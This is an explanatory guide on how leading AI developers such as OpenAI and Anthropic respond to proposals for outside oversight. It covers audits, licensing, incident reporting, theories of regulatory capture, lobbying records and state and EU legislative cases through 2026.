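# How leading AI companies respond to proposals for outside oversight, and how to tell acceptance from neutralisation

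## What outside oversight of AI developers is, and the ways a company can respond

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies are called frontier developers, and American laws usually define them as companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Outside oversight means checks on a frontier developer by people it does not control. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and the companies themselves have proposed many oversight schemes, most of which combine the same few instruments: audits, third-party evaluation, licensing and incident reporting.

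*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for outside oversight because a developer has a conflict of interest when it must judge whether its own model is too risky to release while competing on speed and market position. The paper adds that publishing more would help only so far, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) makes the same case for outsiders, but notes that it is still notoriously hard to build a test of an AI system that reliably measures what the tester wants to measure. A company that objects to a particular check may therefore be protecting itself, or its objection may be correct.

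Companies have backed some of these schemes, rewritten others, delayed some and fought the rest. The response ends in uptake if an outsider can still find a problem and get action taken on it after the company has influenced the scheme, and in neutralisation if the check keeps its name but no longer allows this. A press release in favour of independent oversight is weak evidence of which outcome will follow.

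### The four instruments

An audit checks whether a company follows a stated rule or its own safety framework, which is its published plan for measuring and limiting severe risks. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes first-party audits by the company's own employees, second-party audits by a customer, and third-party audits by someone supposedly independent. In accounting, an auditor counts as independent if the audit fee is the only money it receives from the company. A stricter definition rules out even the fee, as with a public inspection. An audit produces only a report, so any consequences depend on who may act on it. Under Illinois's SB 315, for example, the state attorney general can seek civil penalties against a developer.

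In third-party evaluation, outside testers try to find out what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, and how well its safeguards hold. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues. But where the test has no legal backing, the developer decides what to do about a bad result, and it often has a large say in the timing, the scope and what the testers may publish. Some outside testing is meant to support a company's internal work rather than check it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, lists providing extra expertise or capacity for that work among the functions of third-party assessors.

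Writers on the subject, including Brundage and colleagues, often use "audit" for both generating facts (attacking a safeguard to see if it breaks) and analysing evidence (reading a company's whole argument that its model is safe). In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a LessWrong post, Buck finds this odd because the two seem to him to need different skills and perhaps different organisations. The distinction matters because a company that welcomes independent audits may mean a review of its paperwork in which nobody tests the model.

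Licensing makes an activity unlawful without official permission. Guha and colleagues contrast it with registration, where a developer mostly just tells the government that it exists and what it is building, while a licensing authority reviews and deliberates before granting permission. The licence can apply to a company, to the training of a model or to its release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed licensing to the US Senate in May 2023, and two pairs of senators published their own schemes that year. Governments can also license the examiners. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 that would have the largest developers submit to assessment by government-licensed private bodies called independent verification organisations. When a developer itself needs the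 licence, a bad finding has the most direct effect of any instrument, because the authority refuses or withdraws permission and the company has to stop.

Incident reporting requires a company to tell an authority about a serious failure or near miss within a set time. The company's staff must notice the failure and decide that it counts before any outsider hears of it. Illinois allows 72 hours, or 24 where someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June 2026 bill that would also require developers to report dangerous capabilities. A report gives the authority a reason to investigate and a chance to warn others, and a company that reports late or not at all can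 be fined.

### Four responses, two endings

A company can endorse a proposal by supporting it publicly. It can reshape the proposal by trying to change its text, such as a definition, a threshold or the choice of examiner, or delay it by pushing back the date when a duty takes effect. It can also capture a rule or regulator, which means steering it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. The first three responses are fairly easy to see in press statements, successive drafts and commencement dates, but capture has to be inferred and needs a different kind of proof.

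Readers cannot predict the outcome from any of these responses. OpenAI has endorsed the third-party reviews in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also endorsed the template shared by California, New York and Illinois as the foundation for a de facto national standard. Such support can help an effective audit requirement become law or help a mild bill replace a stricter one, and the endorsement would read the same in either case.

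Delay is just as ambiguous. Most of the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, and its audit requirement a year later. MultiState says the gap leaves time to build auditing expertise. That is a decent reason if people use the time that way, but not if the date arrives with no auditors and the legislature postpones it again. Even capture does not always lead to neutralisation, because a rule that favours the industry may still catch some problems.

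### The baseline checklist

To judge a company's response, a reader needs the proposal as it stood before companies negotiated over it. Comparing that version line by line with the later text shows what changed.

- Whom the rule covers: every developer, or only those above some level of computing power or revenue.
- What triggers the duty: a release, a date in the calendar, an accident, or the company's own judgement that a risk exists.
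- What the examiner sees: the public product, documents the company selects, or the model's internals, records and staff.
- Who chooses the examiner, and who pays.
- Which standard the examiner applies: one that outsiders wrote, or the company's own plan.
- What the public gets to read: the report, a redacted version, a summary or nothing.
- Who can act on a finding, and whether they can fine the company, stop the model or only complain.
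- When the duty starts, and whether the start depends on some further step that may never come.
- Whether anyone can tighten the rule later without passing a new law.

Weakness in one line can make the other eight ineffective. For example, a fully independent auditor with full access will find little if the only standard is a plan that the company wrote and is free to rewrite.

The verdict also depends on the baseline. The Illinois audit requirement looks like an addition when compared with the laws California and New York passed. But MultiState notes that advocates had pushed for an audit requirement in those states too, and that it did not survive in either law. A comparison of only the final laws would miss that omission.

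### What proof of capture requires

Regulatory capture is easy to allege, and the scholars who study it complain about this more than anyone. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines it as a result or process in which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. An argument that capture has happened therefore needs three things: an account of the public interest specific enough to be proved wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and evidence that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

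Most accusations fail on the last part. Neither motive nor benefit is enough to prove it, since a regulated company nearly always has a motive, and an industry can gain from a rule through coincidence, official error or bureaucratic drift, or because a rule that serves the public also suits the industry. Carpenter and Moss illustrate the problem with an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new federal railroad commission. The wise course, Olney wrote, was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". The letter shows only that one interested observer expected the railroads to capture their regulator, though generations of writers have quoted it as proof that they did.

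The reviewer in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* finds Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture exceptionally demanding, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss themselves name only one American case that comes close to meeting it, the old Civil Aeronautics Board's regulation of airline entry, and even there they say the industry's causal role is hard to prove. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture, but think the opposite error, seeing capture where there is none, is far more common. That trade-off is sensible for a historian, but a legislator with a vote next week can't wait for conclusive proof. Carpenter and Moss concede that citizens and policymakers will almost always have to judge on inconclusive data, and those judging can usefully say which of the three parts of the definition is missing.

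Neutralisation is easier to establish because it concerns only what a check can do, regardless of what anyone intended. The text and the first few findings may be enough to show whether it has happened.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information to see whether industry was overwhelming regulators with technical material. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses supplied less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments alone give industry control of the information. It counts what commenters cited and does not cover private meetings or whether a comment changed a rule.

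Capture can also be weak or strong. It is weak when industry influence reduces the good a rule does but leaves the public better off than with no rule. It is strong when the public would do better with no rule at all, or with a complete replacement. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, put this as an inequality. Without capture, a rule is worth having if B − K ≥ η, where B is its benefits, K is its costs, and η is the smallest net benefit that makes the policy worth having. Capture is strong if the loss it causes, C, is large enough that B − K − C < η. For a rule with benefits of 10, costs of 4 and η at zero, a loss of 5 is weak capture because the rule still has a net benefit of 1, while a loss of 7 is strong capture because the rule now does net harm.

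Nobody is likely to have such figures for rules meant mainly to prevent rare disasters. The distinction between weak and strong capture still matters when choosing a remedy. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation suffers from weak capture at most, and weak capture calls for repair. Evidence that companies softened an audit law does not by itself show that the law is worthless.

### The alternative to rule out

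Any company accused of neutralisation or capture may instead have asked for a change because the proposal had a real fault, which the change corrected.

Such faults are common. Licensing has several, according to Guha and colleagues. A regulator has to set the pass mark for a general-purpose model without knowing how people will use it, then decide which of its frequent updates need fresh approval. The costs fall most heavily on small developers, and licensing is especially prone to regulatory capture. A company that opposes licensing may therefore have the better argument, and an incumbent that asks for it may want protection from rivals. New York City required bias audits of hiring software before there was a settled standard for them, then twice postponed enforcement amid many comments and requests for clarification. Brundage and colleagues grade AI audits into four levels of assurance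 and consider the top two not yet feasible, including the one that could rule out serious deception by the company. A developer that resists a legal duty to undergo an audit at those levels today is therefore not evading oversight.

Policy can look friendly to industry even when officials are pursuing the public interest. Moss and Carpenter cite work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on complex industries, where this can happen because officials depend on companies for specialised information. The realistic alternatives to such policy, a ban or no regulation, may be worse.

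In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench the incumbents they are supposed to restrain, so lawmakers should mostly leave new technology to general law and the courts. On that view, a company that fights a new AI statute might be helping the public. The argument is stronger for defamation or fraud, where a court can award damages afterwards, than for the catastrophic risks covered by the recent state laws, where the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

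To judge whether an amendment only corrects a fault in the original text, one has to identify the fault, find out whether people with nothing to gain had already complained of it, and check whether the new wording removes more than the fault. For example, an amendment that raises a threshold to spare university laboratories a licence they could not afford may well be a correction. If it also drops the requirement to publish audit reports, helping the laboratories does not explain that second change.

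### Main proposals, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Proposal |
|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman's Senate testimony on licensing and audits |
| 27 July 2023 | Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act (Warren and Graham) |
| September 2023 | Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act (Blumenthal and Hawley) |
| February 2024 | California SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act (entry into force) |
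| September 2025 | California SB 53 (signature) |
| By April 2026 | New York RAISE Act, amended version |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework for a national AI standard |
| June 2026 | US executive order on voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators |
| 25 June 2026 | House bill on reporting dangerous capabilities |
| 26 June 2026 | Illinois SB 315 (sent to the governor) |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 |

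## Work out what the company gains from each outcome

Once the baseline is established, the first step is to work out what the company gains or loses if the original proposal passes, if a milder version passes, or if nothing passes. Economists and sociologists have offered four explanations for why companies welcome or shape the rules that bind them, and AI executives offer a fifth.

### Five reasons to want a rule

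*The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argues that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. A voter who loses a few dollars to an import quota has no reason to study it, while the industry has enough at stake to supply a political party with votes and money. Industries want subsidies, price-fixing, help against substitute products and, above all, control over who may enter the market. They usually prefer entry control to a subsidy, which newcomers would crowd in to share. One of Stigler's examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. On this account, an established AI company would favour licences, especially ones that are slow and expensive for newcomers to get.

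Stigler's statistical evidence is mixed. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, and the limits were tighter where railway hauls were short and trucks competed most with trains. Haul length, farm trucks and road quality together explained about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. But a legislature that railways did not influence would also have considered road quality. A second test, on when states began licensing occupations, gave results that Stigler described as not robust.

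Half a century after Stigler's article, ProMarket published an essay listing five core weaknesses in it, starting with overclaiming. The economist Sam Peltzman makes a milder version of Stigler's argument, that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms (summarised in Conversable Economist, 2022). For example, established companies can more easily afford drug approval, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market.

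A company can also profit from a rule that raises its costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a dominant firm surrounded by many small competitors. When costs rise for the small firms, they produce less and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if, at its original level of output, the price rises by more than its average cost. It does not have to drive rivals out of business or sell at a temporary loss, as it would in a price war. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

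AI audits could work this way if much of their cost is the same for large and small companies. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year (an invented figure). That is 10% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, but less than 0.1% for Anthropic, which has an annual revenue rate of $65 billion according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). The strategy fails if customers can easily go elsewhere, for instance to foreign models that the rule does not cover.

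Stigler mostly treats an industry as a bloc, but in Salop and Scheffman's model, companies in the same industry have reason to disagree about regulation, and those that can comply most cheaply favour it. A Cato Institute article gives the example of Alcoa, an aluminium company that testified for mandatory climate legislation and wanted the law to take past progress into account when allocating emission permits. Alcoa had already cut its greenhouse gas emissions 22.5% from their 1990 level.

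Other companies accept a small burden now to avoid a larger one later. A trade official for appliance makers once said that the only way to avoid government regulation was "to move faster than the government". Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2000, quote him and turn the idea into a game with three stages. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. Then the firms sell their goods. To keep consumers out of politics, the firms choose a voluntary cut Z that satisfies

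U(Z) = L(Z) − f

where U(Z) is a consumer's welfare if matters rest there, L(Z) is the consumer's welfare after a political fight, less what the lobbying cost, and f is the consumer's share of the cost of getting organised. Because fighting is expensive, consumers will settle for less than a law would have given them.

How much the firms offer depends on how hard it is for the public to organise. If organising is too hard, the firms face no threat and do nothing. As it gets easier, they offer more, up to a point where placating the opposition may cost more than fighting it. They may then abandon voluntary measures altogether. Each firm would also prefer that the others make the effort, so firms can forestall a law more easily when they can coordinate.

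Maxwell and colleagues' evidence comes from 17 toxic chemicals whose release no law then limited. American emissions of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to two conservation groups, which the paper used as a proxy for the threat of regulation. The analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership. The evidence is still indirect, because membership may reflect other differences between states. The data also begin only in 1987, when companies first had to report their releases.

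Forestalling can leave the public better off. In the model, consumers whom the firms keep out of politics do better than if the firms had done nothing voluntarily and consumers had fought for a law, as long as neither side's lobbying much alters the effectiveness of the other's. But the model assumes that the voluntary cut is binding, as it is when a factory installs cleaner equipment. A safety framework isn't binding in this way if its developer can rewrite it next month.

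*Working Law* (2016) brings together the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on what companies do after a vague law passes. She found that American employers responded to civil rights law by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Judges came to accept these as signs of compliance, often without asking whether they reduced discrimination, so the employers' idea of compliance gradually became the legal one. An AI company that stands to gain by defining compliance in this way will probably be comfortable with a law that requires a safety framework but lets the company decide its contents. This doesn't require bad faith, because the staff who design the procedures may believe in them.

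Finally, a company may sincerely want a rule for everyone because it would lose money by being careful alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two developers each earn 3 if both are careful and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Each earns more by rushing whatever the other does, but a law that made both careful would leave each with 3 instead of 1.

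Anthropic's chief executive makes this case for the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access without waiting for anyone else, but says that limiting the pace of AI progress requires rival companies and government support, and eventually other countries. The view has support inside several companies. In July 2026, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of slowing down later with a third party's support, not a pause now.

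Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has a commercial reason to favour limits on the pace of development, and Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would provide time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic's acceptance of evaluators is better evidence of sincerity, because it came before any law required it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that the company had begun working with them by November. But that early start would also make a later legal requirement cheaper for Anthropic than for a rival starting from nothing. Alcoa was in the same position on emissions.

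### When endorsement pays without belief

The forestalling motive is the easiest to put into numbers. The ones here are invented. A strict law would cost a company 100 and has a 40% chance of passing, so doing nothing costs 0.4 × 100 = 40 in expectation. A mild law would cost 15 and would cut the chance of the strict one to 10%. If the strict law would replace the mild one, so that the company never pays for both, endorsing the mild law costs

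0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 100 = 23.5

The company saves 16.5 by supporting a rule that it may consider useless.

Let p be the chance that the strict law passes if the mild one doesn't, and q the chance that it passes if the mild one does. The company gains by endorsing the mild law when 15(1 − q) + 100q < 100p. If p is 40%, q must be below 25/85, or about 29%. Such a company therefore loses by endorsing a mild law that makes stricter ones more likely. If p is below 15%, it loses by endorsing even when the mild law removes the threat entirely, so a company with only this motive should lose interest as the threat fades.

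Nobody knows p for a real bill, but it is often possible to tell whether it is rising or falling. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei published five principles for AI legislation on 30 November 2026, when Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress. That timing fits forestalling. Anthropic's earlier conduct fits it less well, because the company had already proposed compulsory testing and a government power to block models in June, when federal legislation was, by Stanton's account, largely stalled under the Republicans. But states were still passing their own laws, so the threat of regulation remained. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it presented the choice as governing AI "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow", which a company could say from conviction or from fear of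 what a later law would contain.

### Two opposite accusations

Some critics say that AI companies weaken rules. Anthropic, for example, gave cautious support to California's SB 1047 only after revisions it had helped influence, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Amodei later told KQED that the company had worried that the bill's precise tests were too rigid and would soon go out of date.

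Others say the companies want strict rules because these would shut out start-ups and open models, which anyone can download and run. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also held the company principally responsible for a state "regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

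The two men had much the same argument again in August 2026. Amodei, replying to criticism from the investor Gavin Baker, wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks then wrote that a federal agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. He said it would create long queues for approval and handicap the US against China. Kahn mostly takes Amodei's side, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. But the comparison is a poor guide to whether new frontier developers could survive the rules, because a frontier developer, unlike a restaurant, needs a billion dollars of computing to start.

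Both accusations can be true of the same company. It might remove the duties that would burden it most and keep the ones that burden its rivals more than they burden it.

### Whom the thresholds cover

The claim about start-ups can be checked against the size thresholds in the proposals that Anthropic has supported or written.

| Proposal | Main threshold |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Models that cost over $100 million to develop, or need more than a set amount of computing power |
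| SB 53 (2025) | Companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more |
| Anthropic's federal proposal (June 2026) | Models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending |

SB 1047 could have covered a start-up that raised enough money for one very large training run. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies above the revenue threshold, although the enacted text still requires some disclosures and incident reports from smaller developers that train above 10²⁶ operations. According to Quartz (2026), the thresholds in the 2026 proposal combine a test of the model with a test of the company. The computing threshold is a tenth of the usual one in state law, but a small company that crosses it is exempt unless it spends more than $1 billion on research. An ordinary start-up therefore has little to fear from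 any of these, which contradicts Sacks on that point.

Mid-sized rivals are more exposed. A company with $500 million in revenue, 1/130 of Anthropic's reported rate, could face the same testing bill. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a fixed threshold based on a model's characteristics will cover more and smaller firms as frontier models advance beyond it, and would rather regulate companies than models. Adding a revenue test to the computing test deals with much of this problem.

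Size thresholds do little for open models made by large companies. As Ball notes, their developers often cannot monitor how people use them and cannot guarantee the safeguards, which a malicious user can remove. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants the release of a model that fails safety standards to be "blocked or reversed". A company can reverse a release by switching the model off if it runs only on the company's own servers, but it cannot recover copies that people have downloaded. Amodei has said he wants rules to leave room for open models while dealing with their particular risks. Still, the charge of exclusion is much stronger for these models than for start-ups, although the same difficulty gives regulators a real safety reason to treat open models differently.

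The exemptions do not prove good motives either. Stigler expected small firms to have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. An exemption can also protect a company's reputation. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

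### Why motive never settles the case

A sincere company and a calculating one will often endorse the same bill, invite evaluators in before they have to, and ask for the same exemption. Their reasons differ, so it helps to ask what change in circumstances would make a company stop supporting the rule.

| Motive | What should weaken the company's support |
|---|---|
| Keeping newcomers out | Permission becomes quick and cheap to get |
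| Raising rivals' costs | Rivals get an exemption or public help with compliance |
| Forestalling a stricter law | The stricter law loses its chance of passing |
| Compliance on paper | Examiners start testing results instead of reading procedures |
| Binding everyone | Major competitors escape the rule |

Such changes are rare, and companies have mixed motives. A company's lobbying budget is often better evidence of what it wants than an open letter signed by its researchers, who may have little say over that budget. The accusers have interests too, since investors in start-ups generally gain from light regulation.

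Even a correct reading of a company's motive wouldn't settle whether the oversight works. Toxic emissions fell by 40% in five years, and people who lived near the factories benefited even if the owners were only trying to keep legislators away. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself even if Amodei's concern is genuine. A check that depends on the company's sincerity fails when its leadership changes or its money runs short.

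Motive is more useful for deciding which clauses to read first. If the company would profit from burdening its rivals, the important clauses are those that define who is covered and what an exemption requires. If it fears a stricter law, the important clauses are those that stop states or regulators from tightening the rule later.

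## Compare what the company says with what it lobbies and pays for

Motives are hard to observe, but requests to lawmakers usually leave some trace. The next step is to compile a record of these requests and compare it with the company's public statements. Each entry should give the date, the speaker, the audience and the clause the speaker wanted to add, change or remove. The speaker may be the company, an executive spending personal money, a trade group or a political fund, and these are easy to confuse later.

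People most often leave out the specific clause a company wants changed. If a company praises independent audits in an interview and then asks a legislator to let developers choose their own auditors, recording both as "supports audits" hides the difference between them.

### Where to look

| Source | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| US federal lobbying filings | Spending each quarter, lobbyists' names, bills and agencies | Which side the company took and what it asked for |
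| Letters and testimony to legislators | Exact requests, often clause by clause | The calls, meetings and drafts behind them |
| Consultation responses | The company's formal argument and evidence | Whether the argument changed anything |
| Trade-group statements | Positions that members may prefer not to state themselves | Which members agreed |
| Campaign-finance reports | Donors to political funds, and the candidates these support | Donors to many non-profit groups, and what any donor wants |
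| Freedom-of-information releases | Minutes and papers from meetings with officials | Whatever nobody wrote down, and the US Congress, which the federal law does not cover |
| Leaks | Private drafts and memos | Who leaked them, why, and what else exists |

Lobbying filings are the easiest of these to find and probably the easiest to misread. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts AI lobbying in Washington at a record $130 million in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet among the big spenders. OpenAI and Anthropic spent millions in the first quarter of 2026, a new high for each. Any total for AI involves some guesswork, because a company reports one sum for all its lobbying and Microsoft, for example, lobbies on many other issues. The totals also don't show whether a company is fighting regulation or promoting it. OpenAI and Anthropic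 were both spending more while backing competing bills in Illinois.

Consultation responses at least contain arguments. Tran and colleagues studied citations in comments on federal AI proposals. They started with 13,698 comments, some of which they had to request under freedom-of-information law. They dropped mass-campaign duplicates and attachments shorter than two pages, then used a language model to extract every citation from the rest. A typical business comment cited about four sources. Trade groups cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses in comments of the same length, including 3.3 times as many legal sources and 2.3 times as many government ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many research articles they cited.

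Tran and colleagues suggest that companies file informal comments and leave the legal case to their trade associations. If so, anyone who reads only a company's own submission will miss some of the arguments made on its behalf. They also argue that the thin evidence in business comments conflicts with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking". That criticism holds better for research than for law, because the trade groups supply much of the legal support missing from companies' own comments. A company can also describe its own testing without citing anybody, and a citation count would miss that.

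The research that Tran and colleagues review is divided on whether comments change rules. Yackee and colleagues found that agencies do respond to comments and that well-resourced businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. An agency's citing a company in its explanation of a final rule is therefore poor evidence that the company got what it wanted.

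A company can endorse a bill while a trade group it funds fights the same bill, so the company gets credit for its support without much risk that the bill will pass. But members don't always agree with their trade group. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a disagreement over a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. No trade group could have represented the views of all three companies on that bill. Before attributing a trade group's position to a member, a reader should find out whether the member helped set the position, whether it dissented in public, and whether it kept paying afterwards.

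### What researchers have counted

Much of the influence AI companies have never appears in a filing. Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed policy experts about the channels these companies use. Besides ordinary advocacy, they identified agenda-setting, information management, influence over academic research and the media, and what they call cultural capture through status, in which officials defer to people whose standing they admire. Interviews can reveal channels that no register covers, but they can't establish how often a channel works, because they collect experts' beliefs about events the experts may not have seen.

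*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) tries to count the mechanisms of industry influence that appear in news coverage. Seven researchers met weekly for ten months to discuss reports of such influence and listed 27 mechanisms in five categories. The list includes lobbying, private meetings, political contributions, retaliation against whistleblowers, "ethics washing" and hyping technology. Two members of the team then independently read each of 100 articles and marked the mechanisms they found. They recorded 249 instances, and only 11 articles had none.

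The researchers drew 25 of the 100 articles at random from a collection they had assembled on capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods around international AI summits, sampled after the researchers narrowed about 24,600 search results by source, keyword and relevance. Lobbying appears in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. The revolving door, in which officials take jobs in industry or the reverse, appears in 24% of the first and 5% of the second. A single figure for all 100 articles would therefore mix a sample chosen for its subject with one chosen more neutrally. Even the lower figures only describe what Reuters reported in those months, and private lobbying is unlikely to make the news.

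The two readers' initial labels also often differed. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, shared at least one in another 44, and shared none in 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on. This is a reasonable way to correct oversights, and some of the disagreements were missed passages, but another pair of readers could well have reached a total noticeably different from 249.

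A larger difficulty is what counts as an instance. Birhane and colleagues define lobbying as communication intended to influence decisions or create favourable positions, so a company that lobbied for a stricter audit law would also add to the count. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, most of the 249 instances are evidence of opportunity or conduct, but not of whether policy moved away from the public interest as a result. Birhane and colleagues say that they do not measure how much capture occurs. Their list is more useful for finding connections to investigate. For example, it would direct a reader to Cédric O, formerly France's minister for digital affairs, who became a shareholder in and adviser to the French AI developer Mistral. Mistral's statements of its position on regulation would not reveal this.

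### OpenAI in Brussels

In May 2023, Sam Altman testified to the Senate in favour of licensing. A month later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that OpenAI had been pressing European officials to weaken the EU's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. The report drew on European Commission documents that TIME had obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

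According to a summary in International Business Times, OpenAI repeatedly argued with officials over whether general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 should count as "high risk", a label that brings much heavier duties under the Act. Three of its staff met officials in Brussels. OpenAI also proposed amendments, some of which later appeared in the text.

That text was the European Parliament's version, and negotiations continued for months afterwards. The final Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. The match between OpenAI's requests and the 2023 wording suggests that its lobbying had an effect, but other companies wanted similar changes, and legislators may have found the argument convincing. The argument has some merit, because a model that people use mostly to draft emails is not obviously high-risk in the way a system for screening job applicants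 is, and legislators can regulate the use instead of the model.

The two positions don't strictly contradict each other either. Altman was talking about licences for the most powerful models, and a company could want those while thinking that GPT-3 did not belong in the EU's strictest class. The comparison is awkward for OpenAI because the stakes were different. The Senate had no AI licensing bill close to a vote, so Altman's proposal committed the company to very little, whereas the European draft was on its way to becoming law. A company's request about pending legislation generally deserves more weight than its endorsement of an idea.

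The case also shows how late this kind of evidence can come out. TIME published its report on 20 June 2023, six days after the Parliament voted.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in Illinois

OpenAI openly supported Illinois SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced in February 2026. PPC Land describes the bill's central provision as a liability shield for AI developers, covering harms such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or property damage of at least $1 billion. The shield would protect a company only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

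Those conditions leave out ordinary carelessness. Suppose a developer publishes its reports, then overlooks a fault that a competent engineer would have caught, and 200 people die. The shield would apply unless a court found the mistake reckless. Supporters can argue that the bill gives developers a reason to publish reports and a clearer idea of what they may owe. But publishing a report costs very little compared with a billion-dollar judgment, and the threat of such a judgment is one of the few pressures on a developer that doesn't depend on a regulator noticing anything. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) thought the bill very weak and unlikely to pass.

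Anthropic supported a different bill in the same legislature, SB 3261. It would have required developers to publish a safety and child-protection plan, set up a system for reporting incidents, and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The two bills make a good comparison because they were before the same legislature in the same session. In the spring of 2026, the other company wanted less liability for catastrophes, while Anthropic was willing to accept more liability for at least one kind of harm.

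Neither bill became the Illinois audit law, SB 315. By the time the legislature passed that law, OpenAI had endorsed the shared state template, an approach to national standards that it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState. OpenAI may have changed its mind since April, or it may have switched because the earlier bill was unlikely to pass.

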